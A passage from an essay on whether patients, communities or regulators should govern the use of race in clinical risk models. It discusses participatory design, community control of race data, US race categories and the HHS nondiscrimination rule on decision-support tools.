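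Still, a Black woman involved in designing the calculator would have had an obvious reason to ask why it included her race. She might also have asked whether Black women in the earlier data had fewer vaginal births because of their bodies or because of how hospitals treated them. That would have been worth asking, since the later calculator did just as well without race. But it took data and statisticians to find that out, and a doctor could have asked the same question. The example is better evidence for including someone with a reason to object than for putting patients in charge.

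### Four arguments that need separating

Advocates often make several arguments for participatory design without distinguishing them. The arguments have different premises, and they don't all support the same kind of participation.

The most practical argument for designing models with affected communities is that patients know things developers don't. Medical records may show that a woman missed three appointments but not that the clinic had moved to the other side of town. A panel convened by US health agencies says that, to avoid gaps in their knowledge, developers need communities' help in defining the problem and choosing the data (Chin, Afsar-Manesh and colleagues, *Guiding Principles to Address the Impact of Algorithm Bias*, 2023).

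People don't always volunteer what they know. *Participatory AI Considerations for Advancing Racial Health Equity* (Parker, Vardoulakis and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of workshops on creative AI tools in which participants did not bring up questions of justice until the organisers prompted them. The paper concludes that organisers should actively help participants think about the social causes of ill health. That is sensible, but it makes it harder to tell afterwards whether an idea came from the community or the organisers.

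A second argument is that people who bear a risk are owed a say in it. If a calculator's mistakes mainly affect Black women, those women have a claim to be heard even if the developers would have reached the same design without them. Chin and colleagues call engagement an "ethical imperative" because these tools can do so much good or harm.

However, having a say can mean much less than helping to design the model. Chin and colleagues also want hospitals to tell patients when an algorithm is used in their care, how well it works for their demographic group, and whether they can opt out. That might be enough for the birth calculator, since a woman who distrusts the number can ask her doctor to ignore it. Nobody can opt out of a formula that ranks patients for a kidney, because each patient's place depends on everyone else's. So the claim to a collective say is strongest for models that ration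 something scarce, although the people at risk then include everyone on the list, whatever their race.

Trust is another reason to involve communities, and people who take part in these projects mention it constantly. But trust is worth having only if the model deserves it, and a friendly series of workshops could persuade people to trust a bad one. Parker and colleagues also warn that communities lose trust when researchers collect their ideas and never tell them what became of the system. Participants in the Canadian study said much the same about broken commitments. A developer who plans to leave after the prototype may therefore do better not to start such a project.

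The last argument is about legitimacy. Definitions of fairness conflict, and no calculation can settle which one to use, so somebody has to choose. People who would have chosen differently have more reason to accept the decision if those affected had a real part in making it. But this works only if the participants had some power and a credible claim to speak for others, and twenty volunteers can't consent on behalf of every Black patient in the country.

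A team that consults a community for its knowledge may need only a dozen well-chosen people, and can stop when they have nothing new to add. For the community's approval to be legitimate, many more people must take part or choose representatives through some form of election, and those involved must have the power to refuse. Developers who recruit a dozen people for their knowledge shouldn't claim that the community has approved the model.

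### Building a risk model together

Suppose a group of hospitals decides to rebuild the birth calculator as a race-aware model, with patients involved from the start. It recruits 20 women who have had a caesarean, many of them Black or Hispanic. Parker and colleagues advise against recruiting whoever is easiest to reach, so the team also looks for women with different incomes, levels of education and disabilities. It pays the women for their time. In the first few meetings, the developers explain how a risk model works, and the women explain how decisions about birth are really made on the ward.

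The women first consider whether a calculator is worth building by describing their own births. They may say that the doctor had settled on surgery before anyone mentioned the calculator's estimate, or that the nearest hospital did not offer labour after a caesarean. In that case a better calculator would help few of them, and the money should go elsewhere. Parker and colleagues insist that a community may reject AI at any point. Rejection costs least at this stage, because the developer has not yet paid to build the product.

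Participants help choose the outcome that the model predicts. The old calculator predicted vaginal birth, which doctors called success, but some women may care more about avoiding serious bleeding or being able to lift a toddler a week later. The participants rank the outcomes that matter to them, and the developers check which ones the records contain, so that the model has a target patients consider worth predicting. A poor choice of outcome can undermine all the later work. *Building a Healthier Future* (2025), a white paper from the NAACP, the US civil rights organisation, gives the example of an algorithm that uses hospital visits as a proxy for the need for care, which would mislead in the same way as using medical costs.

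The women ask what each input the developers propose stands for. Race will probably take the longest to discuss. The developers can fit the model with and without it, then show how the estimates change for women like them. The women may suggest replacements, such as high blood pressure or the hospital's own caesarean rate, which the developers can also test. The group might use race only to check for unequal errors, or keep it in the prediction if leaving it out turned out to mislead Black women about their chances. Either way, the developers gain new variables to try and a reason for using race that they can defend in public.

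Doctors need a cutoff above which they will encourage labour, and choosing one means deciding which errors are acceptable. Chin and colleagues treat such cutoffs as ethical choices. Suppose that 700 out of 1,000 women would have a vaginal birth if they tried.

| | Low cutoff | High cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Women whom doctors encourage to try labour | 850 | 600 |
| Of these, women who have a vaginal birth | 650 | 500 |
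| Of these, women who go through labour and then have surgery | 200 | 100 |
| Women advised to have surgery who could have had a vaginal birth | 50 | 200 |

Raising the cutoff spares 100 women a failed labour, but another 150 who would have given birth vaginally have caesareans instead. Women who have had an unplanned caesarean are well placed to judge whether that trade-off is worthwhile. They should also see the same figures for each racial group and say how large a difference between groups they would tolerate. Developers can then tune the model to an agreed standard instead of guessing at one.

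A woman who is told "54%" may take the number as a fact about her body. Participants can draft the wording that doctors will use and try it on friends who have not been to the meetings, so the developer finds out what patients will misunderstand while it can still change the text. Parker and colleagues complain that designers rarely ask how people feel about racial bias in health care. Those feelings matter here because a woman who learns that her race lowered her estimate may give up on labour or on the hospital.

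Before launch, the group agrees on what would make the hospitals stop using the model. They might suspend it if, over six months, Black women have vaginal births ten percentage points more often than it predicts. One participant in the Canadian study said that a project should have no "points of no return". Setting the figure in advance makes a bad result harder to explain away and lets the developer know what to monitor and when to act.

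### What researchers have tried so far

Few projects have come close to this. Parker and colleagues, all at Google, searched the ACM Digital Library, a large archive of computing research, and screened 167 articles. Only 14 dealt with both health equity and designing health AI with people outside the research team. They added 11 others for context and read all 25 closely, using a public health framework that traces ill health to laws, housing, income and racism as well as individual behaviour.

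They found eight gaps. Few projects focused on racial health equity or its social causes, and few worked with whole communities. Researchers seldom reported what participants already knew about AI, or helped them think about who has power over it. They also paid little attention to emotions, relationships and aspects of well-being other than the absence of disease. Most projects met their participants only once. Only two of the nine studies that did research with people on health equity brought them together in groups.

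The search covered computing research, so it could have missed projects in medical journals, though the count of 21 papers in 10,880 suggests there aren't many. Parker and colleagues recommend eight strategies, including shared learning and design groups that last for years. They also want communities to help set priorities and safeguards for health AI as a whole, because people who are asked only to label data or comment on features have no say in what gets built. These proposals are less certain than the gaps they address, since they come from reading the literature, and Parker and colleagues ask others to test them with the communities concerned.

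Members of Abejirinde's team had built two machine-learning models for Ontario, Canada, one to predict who will develop type 2 diabetes and the other to predict its complications. The models' predictions were about equally reliable across ethnic groups, immigration statuses and levels of deprivation. The team planned to introduce them in Peel, a region where diabetes is especially common among South Asian, Arab, African and some other groups.

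The researchers drew ten principles of community engagement from six papers. In May 2024 they took the list to a 90-minute workshop with 30 people. Six were patients or caregivers, two represented community organisations, seven were health care providers or leaders from the local public health department, and the other 15 belonged to the project team or its funder.

Twenty-three people voted on the principles. Trust came first, followed by equity, accountability, transparency, codesign and the project's alignment with the community's values. Participants also wanted the team to work through faith groups and community health workers, and to keep engaging people after the project ended.

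The list is reasonable, but two of the original principles, power-sharing and empowerment, did not make the top six. It is hard to know whether patients would have left them out, because so many of the participants were the project's own people and the study reports only the combined ranking. Abejirinde and colleagues admit that patients had no part in choosing the problem or building the models. They plan a community advisory group for the later stages, after the outcome and the inputs have been set.

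The largest consultation was held in the United States by AIM-AHEAD, a consortium that the National Institutes of Health set up in 2021 to involve under-represented researchers and communities in health AI. *Community perspectives on AI/ML and health equity* (Vishwanatha, Christian and colleagues, 2023) describes six online listening sessions that the consortium ran in February 2022. Of the 977 people who registered, 557 attended. They spoke or typed answers to eight sets of questions, and two evaluators read the transcripts for common themes.

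Six themes came out of this:

- work through local networks, and adapt generic models to local communities
- bring more diversity into data, research and the workforce
- explain AI in plain language until it becomes familiar
- remove barriers such as a lack of training and equipment
- share data and methods openly while protecting privacy
- involve communities at every step of the consortium's own work

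One person in the health care session passed on a warning from another group, which did not want to lose its cultural identity because someone wanted "to help all of us". A model that sorts people into a few racial categories risks causing that loss.

But the sessions drew mostly professionals. The one for community organisations had 73 people, or 13% of the total, compared with 178 in the academic session. The questions also leaned towards using AI. Organisers asked about barriers to using it and its importance for health equity, but not whether some uses should be ruled out, so the sessions were a poor way to find out whether people would rather not have a model at all.

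A separate AIM-AHEAD working group wrote the consortium's ethics and equity principles. It used a modified Delphi process, in which members discuss, rank and vote in rounds until they agree (Hendricks-Sturrup, 2023, *Developing Ethics and Equity Principles, Terms, and Engagement Tools*). The group had 51 members in its first year and about 40 in its second, all investigators or fellows in the consortium. It settled on five principles: build trust with communities, design AI with intention, "cocreate, do not dictate", build capacity, and reset the rules. It also cut a list of 28 terms to a glossary of 12, including race.

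Chin and colleagues had more contact with the public. Their work began in 2020, when Congress wrote to a federal health research agency to ask how clinical algorithms contribute to racial bias. Four federal bodies then recruited a panel of nine. The panel held a two-day public meeting with specialists, drafted its principles, and took comments on the draft from patients, community representatives and the public at an online meeting in May 2023. The final version sets out five principles for every phase of an algorithm's life cycle: developers and health systems should promote equity, be transparent, engage communities, state fairness trade-offs openly and accept responsibility for results. The panel also wants redress for people harmed by biased algorithms.

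Only researchers wrote "cocreate, do not dictate", and a panel that calls for engagement in every phase brought in patients to comment on its draft. Their advice may still be right. But if institutions that believe in participatory design find it this hard to practise, a company trying to ship a product will find it harder.

### The power to stop a system

The NAACP's white paper, written with a corporate partner, goes further than the academic proposals in calling for community voices with real authority to raise concerns or even "shut down a system". It reports that community members want to know who is responsible when an AI system goes wrong and who can turn it off.

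The white paper's detailed plan for health systems is more cautious. A review board that includes community representatives would have to approve every AI system before use. Project managers would assess each system's effect on equity at the start and again after launch. Patients would have a right to know whether AI is used in their care, whether its developers trained and tested it on representative data, and what its risks are. Hospitals would publish a yearly report on equity. But the plan leaves monitoring after launch to compliance teams and data scientists, and it includes no procedure for a community to switch a system off.

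The omission matters because many failures appear only in use. For instance, a calculator could become less accurate for Hispanic women when a hospital changes how it manages labour, and approval before launch would not prevent that. The NAACP's own chapter on maternal health describes wearable sensors that are inaccurate on darker skin and recommends regular audits of such tools, broken down by demographic group, but these audits are useful only if somebody has to act on the results.

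A community panel's power to stop a model would need rules. Stopping a model can also hurt patients if it was catching illnesses that doctors miss, so the hospital would need a fallback ready. Drug trials offer a rough precedent, because an independent board reviews the results as they come in and can recommend ending the trial early. A community panel could have the right to suspend a model for a fixed period, say 30 days, while outside auditors check the complaint. This would give the panel leverage without letting a few people permanently end a useful service.

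### Expertise, cost, delay and scale

The most serious doubt about participatory design is whether patients have the expertise for it. It took specialists to show that simply deleting the race term made the kidney formula less accurate for Black patients. But participatory design doesn't require patients to do that work. In the birth example, the women choose the aims and decide which errors are tolerable, and the developers report the trade-offs of each choice.

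The division is imperfect because choosing inputs sensibly depends on statistical facts that are hard to explain in an evening. Training helps. Parker and colleagues praise a workshop on language technology for maternal health whose organisers taught participants how large language models work and what risks they carry. But researchers rarely check how much participants have understood, so they can't be sure whether people are making their own choices or agreeing with whoever gave the presentation.

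The objection about cost is easier to answer, though only in part. The Canadian team gave its patients, caregivers and community representatives CAD 150 each, about CAD 1,200 in total, plus travel. Staff time over several years would cost far more. Parker and colleagues reply that fixing a design early is cheaper than repairing it later, and Vishwanatha and colleagues expect savings on health care, but neither group gives figures for health AI. The kidney formula shows how much work a late repair can take, since every US transplant centre had to search old records for lost waiting time. It is unclear whether involving patients in 1999 would have prevented that mistake.

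Some advocates accept that participation is slow and see this as a good thing. Hendricks-Sturrup argues that emphasizing speed rewards institutions that already have money and skills, and wants developers to slow down until others can take part. Researchers who worked with Black churches on health chatbots ran workshops over several years, a period in which a commercial model may go through several versions.

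Parker and colleagues suggest standing groups, whose members learn the subject once and get faster with practice. This should help with new models, but it helps less when a harmful formula is already in use, because the formula continues to harm patients while the group meets. In such cases, a hospital should act on the evidence it has and involve patients in designing the replacement.

The hardest problem is scale. A company builds a model once and sells it to hundreds of hospitals, so the women who helped design it in Chicago may want different things from the women it is used on in rural Texas. People at the AIM-AHEAD sessions wanted communities to adapt generic models to local needs. But if hospitals change a formula one by one, patients can face different formulas at different hospitals, as kidney patients did in 2021.

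One way to address this is to divide the decisions. A national group of patients could work with the developer on the purpose, the outcome and the inputs, so that a woman gets the same estimate at every hospital. Each hospital could then settle the cutoff, the explanation and the conditions for withdrawal with its own patients. Vendors would have to let hospitals adjust these settings and show them how the model performs on local patients. Small hospitals would also need to share a patient group, much as participants in Peel wanted one regional body instead of a new one for every project.

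This approach is poorly suited to general-purpose language models, because their makers don't design them for maternity wards or any particular group of patients, and no hospital can change the data they were trained on. Patients could still help a hospital decide which uses to allow and what to test first. Parker and colleagues cite a study in which commercial language models repeated the false claim that Black people have thicker skin, a myth that has led doctors to give Black patients too little pain relief. A patient whose doctor has dismissed their pain might well think to test for this myth.

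## The case for community control of race data

Patients who help design a model still have to work with records that other people made. In the birth calculator example, the women could choose the outcome that mattered most to them, but the developers could predict it only if hospitals had recorded it. Race data also depend on earlier decisions. Someone chose the categories on the form, a clerk or a patient filled it in, and someone else later agreed to give the file to a developer. Supporters of community control argue that these decisions determine much of what a model can do, so the people the data describe should control them.

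Under community control, a body answerable to the group would decide how hospitals define and collect data about its members' race, and who may use the data and for what. This would give the group more power than being consulted about a finished dataset. A developer who shows Black patients a file and invites comments may learn that half the race entries are guesses. But by then it is too late to ask the patients their race, and the developer already has the file, even if the people consulted object to the project. A group with control could have changed the form before anyone filled it in, and could have refused to release the file.

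### How race gets into a record

Hospitals often record a patient's race without asking the patient. Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen (2025), in *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data*, describe clerks who fill in the answer from a patient's appearance or last name. Many staff find the question awkward and worry, with some reason, about giving offence. In one study, 28% of respondents were uncomfortable sharing this information with a clerk or administrator. Analysts sometimes fill the remaining gaps by inferring race from surnames and addresses, which gives only a probability for each patient.

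The resulting records can be very poor. In one New York City health system with 2.5 million patients, 57.9% had no race or ethnicity in their electronic record. Among patients there who entered their own race or ethnicity, 66.5% gave an answer that differed from their record. A smaller survey at two clinics in the city found mismatches for 33% of respondents at one and 22% at the other. People may answer differently when the list of options changes, so not every mismatch is a clerical error.

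Errors in recorded race are more common for some groups than others. When researchers compared the records of patients who had stayed in two different hospitals, Black and White patients usually had the same race recorded at both, but patients in every other category often did not. Another study compared administrative records with patients' own answers and found low agreement for Asian people, Pacific Islanders and Native Americans.

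A wrong race entry can harm a patient directly if the model is race-aware, because the patient gets a result meant for someone of another race. Wrong entries can also make a model seem fairer than it is when it is tested for bias. Suppose a model misses 30% of sick Native American patients and 10% of sick White patients. If a third of the sick patients recorded as Native American are really White, an auditor will find a miss rate of about 23% in that group (two-thirds of 30 plus one-third of 10). The White group's rate will stay close to 10%, because the group is so much larger that a few misrecorded patients barely affect it. The auditor will therefore measure a gap of about 13 percentage points instead of 20.

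Missing race entries can also cause an audit to overlook patients the hospital serves badly. An auditor who leaves out everyone without a recorded race may be testing the model mainly on patients the hospital knows well.

Pooling data from several hospitals adds to the confusion. Tsalidis and colleagues draw on a National Institutes of Health project that is assembling the records of more than 100,000 critically ill patients. All the hospitals used the two standard ethnicity options, but some had over 100 subcategories beneath them. Some gave people with parents of different races a single "multiracial" box, while others let them tick several races. The same patient could therefore fall into different groups at different hospitals.

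These faults are a strong argument for letting patients describe themselves but a weaker one for community control, because a hospital could train its clerks and give patients a form without handing power to anyone. Tsalidis and colleagues recommend roughly this approach. They also want developers to state publicly how good their race data are, and hospitals to listen to local communities when refining their categories. The case for community control depends on who writes the categories and who can release the data.

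### Who writes the categories

In the United States, the federal government sets the official race categories. The Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's executive office, issues Statistical Policy Directive No. 15, a standard that federal agencies must follow when they collect race data. Hospitals can add finer categories, but those that report under the federal rules must be able to combine them into the official ones. The standard has changed twice since 1977.

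| | 1977 | 1997 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian people and Pacific Islanders | One category | Two categories | Two categories |
| Hispanic or Latino people | Ethnicity, separate from race | Ethnicity, separate from race | One option in a combined question |
| Middle Eastern or North African people | White | White | Their own category |
| People of mixed race | One category only | May choose several | May choose several |

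The 1977 rule classified people of mixed race by how their community saw them. It put them in the category that "most closely reflects the individual's recognition in his community", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026).

By 2020 the 1997 version was failing too. In the 2020 census, 43.5% of the people who identified as Hispanic or Latino, over 23 million, either gave no race or were counted only as "some other race". The Office of Management and Budget's *Revisions to OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024) describes how officials replaced it. A working group of federal staff from 35 agencies drew up proposals, relying heavily on a 2015 Census Bureau test of 1.2 million homes, with about 75,000 follow-up interviews. The public sent in more than 20,000 comments. The group also held 94 half-hour listening sessions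 and three online town halls, which about 3,350 people joined and where just over 200 spoke. Officials consulted tribal leaders separately.

This is consultation on Arnstein's ladder, though few hospitals could match its scale. Federal staff wrote the recommendations, and the Office of Management and Budget decided which to accept.

The new Middle Eastern or North African category is the clearest success. People from these groups had wanted one for decades, and nearly all the comments on it were in favor. Several commenters also wanted the category to name Armenians, Somalis and Sudanese people. Officials declined because most people in those three groups had not chosen the category when it was offered in the 2015 test. This complicates the case for community control, because the test results may have reflected the views of ordinary Armenians better than the comments written on their behalf.

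Afro-Latinos have more cause for complaint. Some commenters feared that a combined question would lead many of them to tick only "Hispanic or Latino", leaving Black Latinos undercounted. The large test found no significant difference in their numbers. In later interviews, however, about half the Afro-Latino participants ticked only "Hispanic or Latino", although they had also ticked "Black" when they signed up. Officials adopted the question anyway and promised more research. An Afro-Latino body with a veto could have made them do the research first, but then millions of other Latinos would have been left with a question that didn't work for them. A category on a national form affects several groups, so no group can govern it alone.

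The revised standard is still in force, but the government has been backing away from it. The Office of Management and Budget (2025) moved the final compliance deadline from March to September 2029. The Office of Management and Budget (2026) then gave agencies until March 2027 to submit plans originally due in September 2025. In May 2026 the Census Bureau announced, in a supplement to a federal notice, that its main yearly survey would use the 1997 categories in 2027. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026) reports that the bureau had confirmed the opposite as recently as April. It also notes that Russell Vought, who directs the Office of Management and Budget, founded a think tank that calls the standard a foundation for "state-sanctioned racism".

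In September 2026 the administration proposed to stop asking about race and ethnicity in the 2030 census, although every census since 1790 has covered race, according to NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026). The Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) argues that the count exists to apportion seats in Congress and should be "colorblind". The public filed nearly 150,000 comments on the proposal, according to The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026).

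The yearly survey would still ask about race, but it depends on the census as a benchmark (Axios, *Trump's census plan could reshape voting maps, eliminate race questions*, 2026). Grossi (2026) summarises the concern for health in *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap*. Researchers calculate a racial group's disease rate by dividing the number of cases by the group's population, which they get from the census.

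These events support the case for community control more strongly than any argument about accuracy does. Two years of consultation and a decade of research produced a standard that officials could shelve without asking the people who took part. A community that held its own data would be less exposed to a change of government. But no community can run its own census, and much of what researchers know about racial gaps in health depends on census data.

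### Four models of control

The best-known statement of the idea, the CARE principles, comes from Indigenous peoples. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The principles were drafted at a workshop in Gaborone, Botswana, in November 2018, according to ELOKA, a data service that works with Arctic communities. *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2020) describes them as a response to the tension between Indigenous rights over data and the push for open data and machine learning. Scientists who favour open data want it to be easy to find and reuse. The CARE principles also cover who benefits and who may refuse. The University of Cambridge's *CARE principles* says Indigenous peoples' authority to control their data "must be respected".

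CARE is a set of principles, so it has no committee to receive applications and no penalty for ignoring it. The UK Data Service's *CARE data principles* extends it to other marginalised communities, which makes it useful well beyond Indigenous data, but does not specify whom a hospital should contact.

First Nations in Canada have gone further with OCAP, which stands for ownership, control, access and possession. The First Nations leaders of a national health survey developed it in the late 1990s, after outsiders had long studied their communities and left with the results. Under OCAP, a First Nation collectively owns information about its people, much as a person owns their personal information. It has a say over every stage of a study, can see data about itself wherever they are held, and decides who else can see them. Possession means physically holding the data, which may matter most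 in practice because whoever runs the server can refuse a request.

Black people in Ontario have no equivalent of a First Nations government. In 2021 the Black Health Equity Working Group, a group of Black health leaders and researchers in the province, published the Engagement, Governance, Access and Protection (EGAP) framework. It would create community governance tables, which are standing bodies of Black residents that decide how institutions collect, analyse and share health data about Black communities. These bodies would have delegated power under the framework, but no law requires an Ontario hospital to set one up or follow its decisions.

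In New Zealand, supporters of Māori data governance base it on the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between the British Crown and Māori chiefs. They regard data about Māori as a taonga, a treasure that Māori have a right to protect. Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori Data Sovereignty Network, helped develop CARE, according to the University of Auckland's *CARE principles for Indigenous data*. Health services have so far applied the idea mostly through committee membership. In Waitematā, part of greater Auckland, the group that reviews AI projects includes Māori health expertise. This gives Māori a voice before a model reaches patients, but a hospital committee member has less power than a First Nation with its own server. Control of data also does not settle how a government may use ethnicity, as the dispute over New Zealand's surgical priority score showed.

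### What happens when a developer asks for access

Suppose a company wants the records of 40,000 Black patients in Ontario to build a model that predicts kidney failure. It would ordinarily apply to the hospitals, whose privacy officers and ethics committees would check that nobody could identify a patient. Those checks protect individuals but don't cover whether the model might make Black patients as a group worse off, for example by leading insurers to charge them more.

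A governance table would start with that question. It would ask what the company means by race, whether clerks or patients recorded it, and who will be able to buy the model. It could turn the company down or set conditions. It could sensibly require the company to work on the data inside a secure system and never take a copy, because demanding a file back achieves little once a model has been trained on it. It might also require the company to show the community the results for Black patients before publication, and to apply again before using the data for another product.

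First Nations in Ontario already have a version of this control. ICES, a research institute that holds the province's linked health records, has an agreement with the Chiefs of Ontario, an organisation that represents First Nations there. Researchers who want to use First Nations data at ICES need First Nations approval as well as the usual reviews. The arrangement works because one institution holds the data and one recognised body can speak for the people in them. Neither condition would hold for a US company that buys records from dozens of hospitals.

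### Documentation instead of control

A large international project has tried to improve health data without changing who controls them. STANDING Together, led from Birmingham in England, produced 29 recommendations for the datasets behind medical AI. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the researchers reviewed existing standards, surveyed experts and drafted 30 items. They then ran a Delphi process, the method of repeated voting that AIM-AHEAD also used for its principles. In the first round, 194 people from 25 countries voted, and in the second, 106 voted. In a third round, 71 of the participants voted on an item that had emerged late. Finally, 26 people met in person, dropped three of the 32 items under consideration and agreed on the rest. Counting interviews and a public consultation, more than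 350 people from 58 countries contributed.

Patients were more involved than in most such projects. Two were co-investigators, and a committee of 12 public members met every quarter to guide the content and wording. Several of them describe the experience in *Exploring patient and public participation in the STANDING Together initiative* (Gath, Leung and colleagues, 2024). They helped design the consensus process and were paid, and one remarks that "we weren't here just for decoration!" Another worried that public members had to identify the gaps in their own knowledge, which is hard in such a technical subject. They also insist that there is no single patient voice.

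Of the 29 recommendations, 18 concern how dataset creators should document their data, according to HTN's *Research study involving 350 experts from 58 countries offers recommendations* (2025). Dataset creators should say who is in the data and who is missing, how they recorded characteristics such as race, and how they made the main decisions. The other 11 concern how developers use the data, including testing whether a model works less well for some groups. Alderman and colleagues argue that every dataset has faults, so users should see an honest list of them as a strength and be wary of datasets that lack one.

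A dataset could meet all 29 recommendations even if the people in it objected to the whole project. Its label might show that clerks guessed a third of the race entries, but nothing would oblige the hospital to ask the patients. Xiaoxuan Liu, who led the work, acknowledges the limits of repairing data in the University of Birmingham's *New Recommendations to Increase Transparency and Tackle Potential Bias*, comparing it to "wiping the mirror to remove a stain on your shirt".

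Still, documentation has a big practical advantage, because any hospital can start on it immediately, whereas community control has to be negotiated with each community. Documentation would also help a community that did have control, which would need to know what is wrong with a dataset to decide sensibly whether to release it.

### Smaller datasets, slower tests and groups without institutions

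Every refusal makes a dataset smaller, and the groups with the most reason to refuse are often small already. Suppose a model misses 20% of the sick patients from one group in a test. If the test included 100 sick patients from that group, the true miss rate is probably between 12% and 28%. With only 25, it could be from about 4% to 36%, a range that is nearly useless for deciding whether the model is safe. The Office of Management and Budget gave its detailed tick boxes to the largest groups within each category for much the same reason.

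Supporters of community control can reply that trust also affects the size of a dataset. A patient who won't tell a clerk her race might tell an organisation she trusts to protect the answer. This is plausible, and the New York records could be much improved. But community control could either enlarge or shrink a dataset, and finding out which would require comparing hospitals with and without it.

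A more serious difficulty is that a community can't stop a company from building a model by refusing to share its data. If Black communities in Ontario refused the kidney company, it could train its model on other patients' data and sell it to the same hospitals. The hospitals would then be using a model on Black patients that nobody had trained or tested on data from them. Control over data protects people only if hospitals also agree not to use a model on a group without evidence that it works for that group.

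Community control could also delay tests for bias. An auditor who suspects that a model is failing Native American patients needs their race data quickly, but a board that meets four times a year might take months to agree. A hospital might also use the board as an excuse to avoid an embarrassing audit. The best solution is to set separate rules for testing models and building them. A community could give any qualified auditor standing permission to test models on its data inside a secure system, as long as the community sees the results. It would keep its veto over new products. This would remove most of the delay, and the community would lose little of the power that matters.

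Individuals can also disagree with their group. A Black woman with kidney disease may want researchers to have her records even if a governance table has refused. OCAP can be defended against this objection because First Nations are self-governing peoples and can make collective decisions as other governments do. That defence is much weaker for a table whose members she never voted for, so EGAP's authority depends on how its members are chosen. One compromise would let her volunteer her own records for a study while the table kept control of bulk releases.

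Community control helps groups without their own institutions least. First Nations and Māori have treaties, leaders and, in many cases, membership lists. Middle Eastern and North African Americans have had an official category only since 2024, and there is no agreement on how many of them there are. *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?* (Meguerditchian, 2026), written for the Pew Research Center, gives estimates from 3.1 to 5.2 million, depending on how researchers count ancestry, race and language. A hospital that wanted to give this group control of its members' data would first have to decide who belongs to it, including whether Somali patients do. Until these patients have an organisation they recognise as representing them, accurate self-reported records and honest documentation would help them more than a veto that nobody can exercise on their behalf.

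## The case for rules made by regulators and legislators

Some people see race in medicine as a matter of civil rights, like race in housing or employment, and want legislators and regulators to set limits that bind every hospital and developer. Much of the appeal of a civil rights law is that it protects a Somali patient in Minneapolis whether or not Somali patients have an organisation to speak for them. Doctors, patients and communities could still advise, but hospitals would have to obey the limits even if they ignored the advice. A patient who thought a hospital had broken the law could complain or sue, and voters who disliked the law could elect people to change it, whereas they could not vote out the eGFR task force.

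The NAACP regards its campaign on health AI as central to its civil rights mission, according to The Star's *NAACP pressing for ‘equity-first’ AI standards in medicine* (2025). If fair treatment by health AI is a civil right, a hospital that has discriminated against a patient can't defend itself by pointing out that most patients were better off, or that a committee of specialists approved the formula.

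The law has changed American hospitals before. In 1966 the federal government refused to pay segregated hospitals under the new Medicare programme. More than a thousand of them integrated within months, which was far more than decades of moral argument had achieved.

### What the US rule requires

The main US rule on race in clinical tools rests on section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. Section 1557 bans discrimination by race, among other grounds, in health programmes that receive federal money, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces it. Section 92.210 of HHS's regulation *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024) applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools".

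The definition of these tools is broad. It includes paper flowcharts, the race-adjusted kidney formula, AI models and the software insurers use to judge whether a treatment is necessary. It excludes programs for billing, scheduling or staffing unless they relate to clinical decisions.

The rule covers anyone who runs a health programme with federal money, including nearly all hospitals, most doctors and many insurers. It also covers HHS's own programmes and the insurance marketplaces that the Act created. A developer has to comply only if it belongs to one of these groups. An ordinary software company doesn't, so the legal duty usually falls on the hospital that bought the model.

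Since 1 May 2025, covered organisations have had to make "reasonable efforts" to find out which of their tools use inputs that measure race, and to keep looking as they adopt new ones. For every tool they find, they must also make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination. HHS judges each case on its facts. When it assesses the search, it may consider:

- the organisation's size and resources
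- whether it used the tool as the developer intended or customised it
- whether the developer had warned it about possible discrimination or told it that race was an input
- whether it has a process for evaluating tools, such as reading the medical literature or reviewing complaints

Suppose a large teaching hospital and a rural clinic both own spirometers that correct for race. HHS would expect the hospital, which has an IT department and perhaps a health equity officer, to have found the correction. For the clinic, reading its specialty society's bulletins might be enough. If either suspects that a purchased model uses race, it should check public sources or ask the developer, but it doesn't have to obtain the training data.

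HHS gives the eGFR formula as an example of how to reduce the risk. A hospital could switch to the 2021 formula, which omits race, or keep the old one and make sure staff follow proper protocols when they use it. Commenters had suggested compulsory staff training, annual reports and other specific steps. HHS called many of these good practice but required none, so two hospitals with the same formula could respond very differently and both comply.

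The duty to search has a large gap because it applies only to inputs that measure race directly. The general ban on discrimination does extend to proxies, and HHS tells hospitals to be careful with tools known to use them but doesn't require anyone to search for them. The duty therefore doesn't cover a model that uses past spending as a proxy for medical need, even though commenters cited that kind of model as a danger. HHS limited the duty for a practical reason, which is that almost any variable can carry some information about race, but the limit makes the rule weakest on the race-blind models that are hardest for patients and doctors to check.

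### How comments shaped it

HHS first proposed the provision in August 2022 as a single sentence banning discrimination through "clinical algorithms". The department received 85,280 comments on the whole regulation, which also covered sex discrimination, translation and other topics. More than four in five were copies of form letters from 30 campaigns. The detailed comments on algorithms led to substantive changes, though HHS rejected several of the most demanding requests.

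| What commenters asked for | What HHS did |
|---|---|
| A clear definition that includes AI | Covered any tool, automated or not, that supports clinical decisions |
| Clear steps for complying | Added the duty to search, and listed what it may consider |
| A duty to reduce harm from biased tools | Added one, but left the method to each organisation |
| Notices telling patients which tools a hospital uses | Refused, because tools change often and notices cost money |
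| Shared liability for developers | Refused, unless the law already covers the developer |
| Time to prepare | Delayed the new duties by 300 days |

The American Hospital Association (AHA) worried that the proposal would discourage hospitals from using helpful tools. It urged HHS to support the appropriate use of race in clinical decisions, and wrote that beneficial algorithms must "not be over-deterred". This concern was reasonable, because a hospital that doesn't know whether a race-aware model is legal may drop it even if it helps Black patients.

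The final rule doesn't ban race as an input. HHS says organisations may use tools to identify and address health disparities, so long as the use isn't unlawful discrimination. The hospitals got most of what they wanted, but they need to know which uses of race are unlawful, and the condition leaves that unclear. HHS adds that race is "highly suspect" as an input, whereas age will more often have a clinical purpose.

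HHS was wrong to refuse to require notices to patients. It relies partly on complaints to find violations, and a patient who doesn't know that a calculator used her race has no reason to complain. Commenters made this point, and HHS replied that it can also open reviews itself, but that helps only if it has enough staff and is willing to do so.

### The rule's force in late 2026

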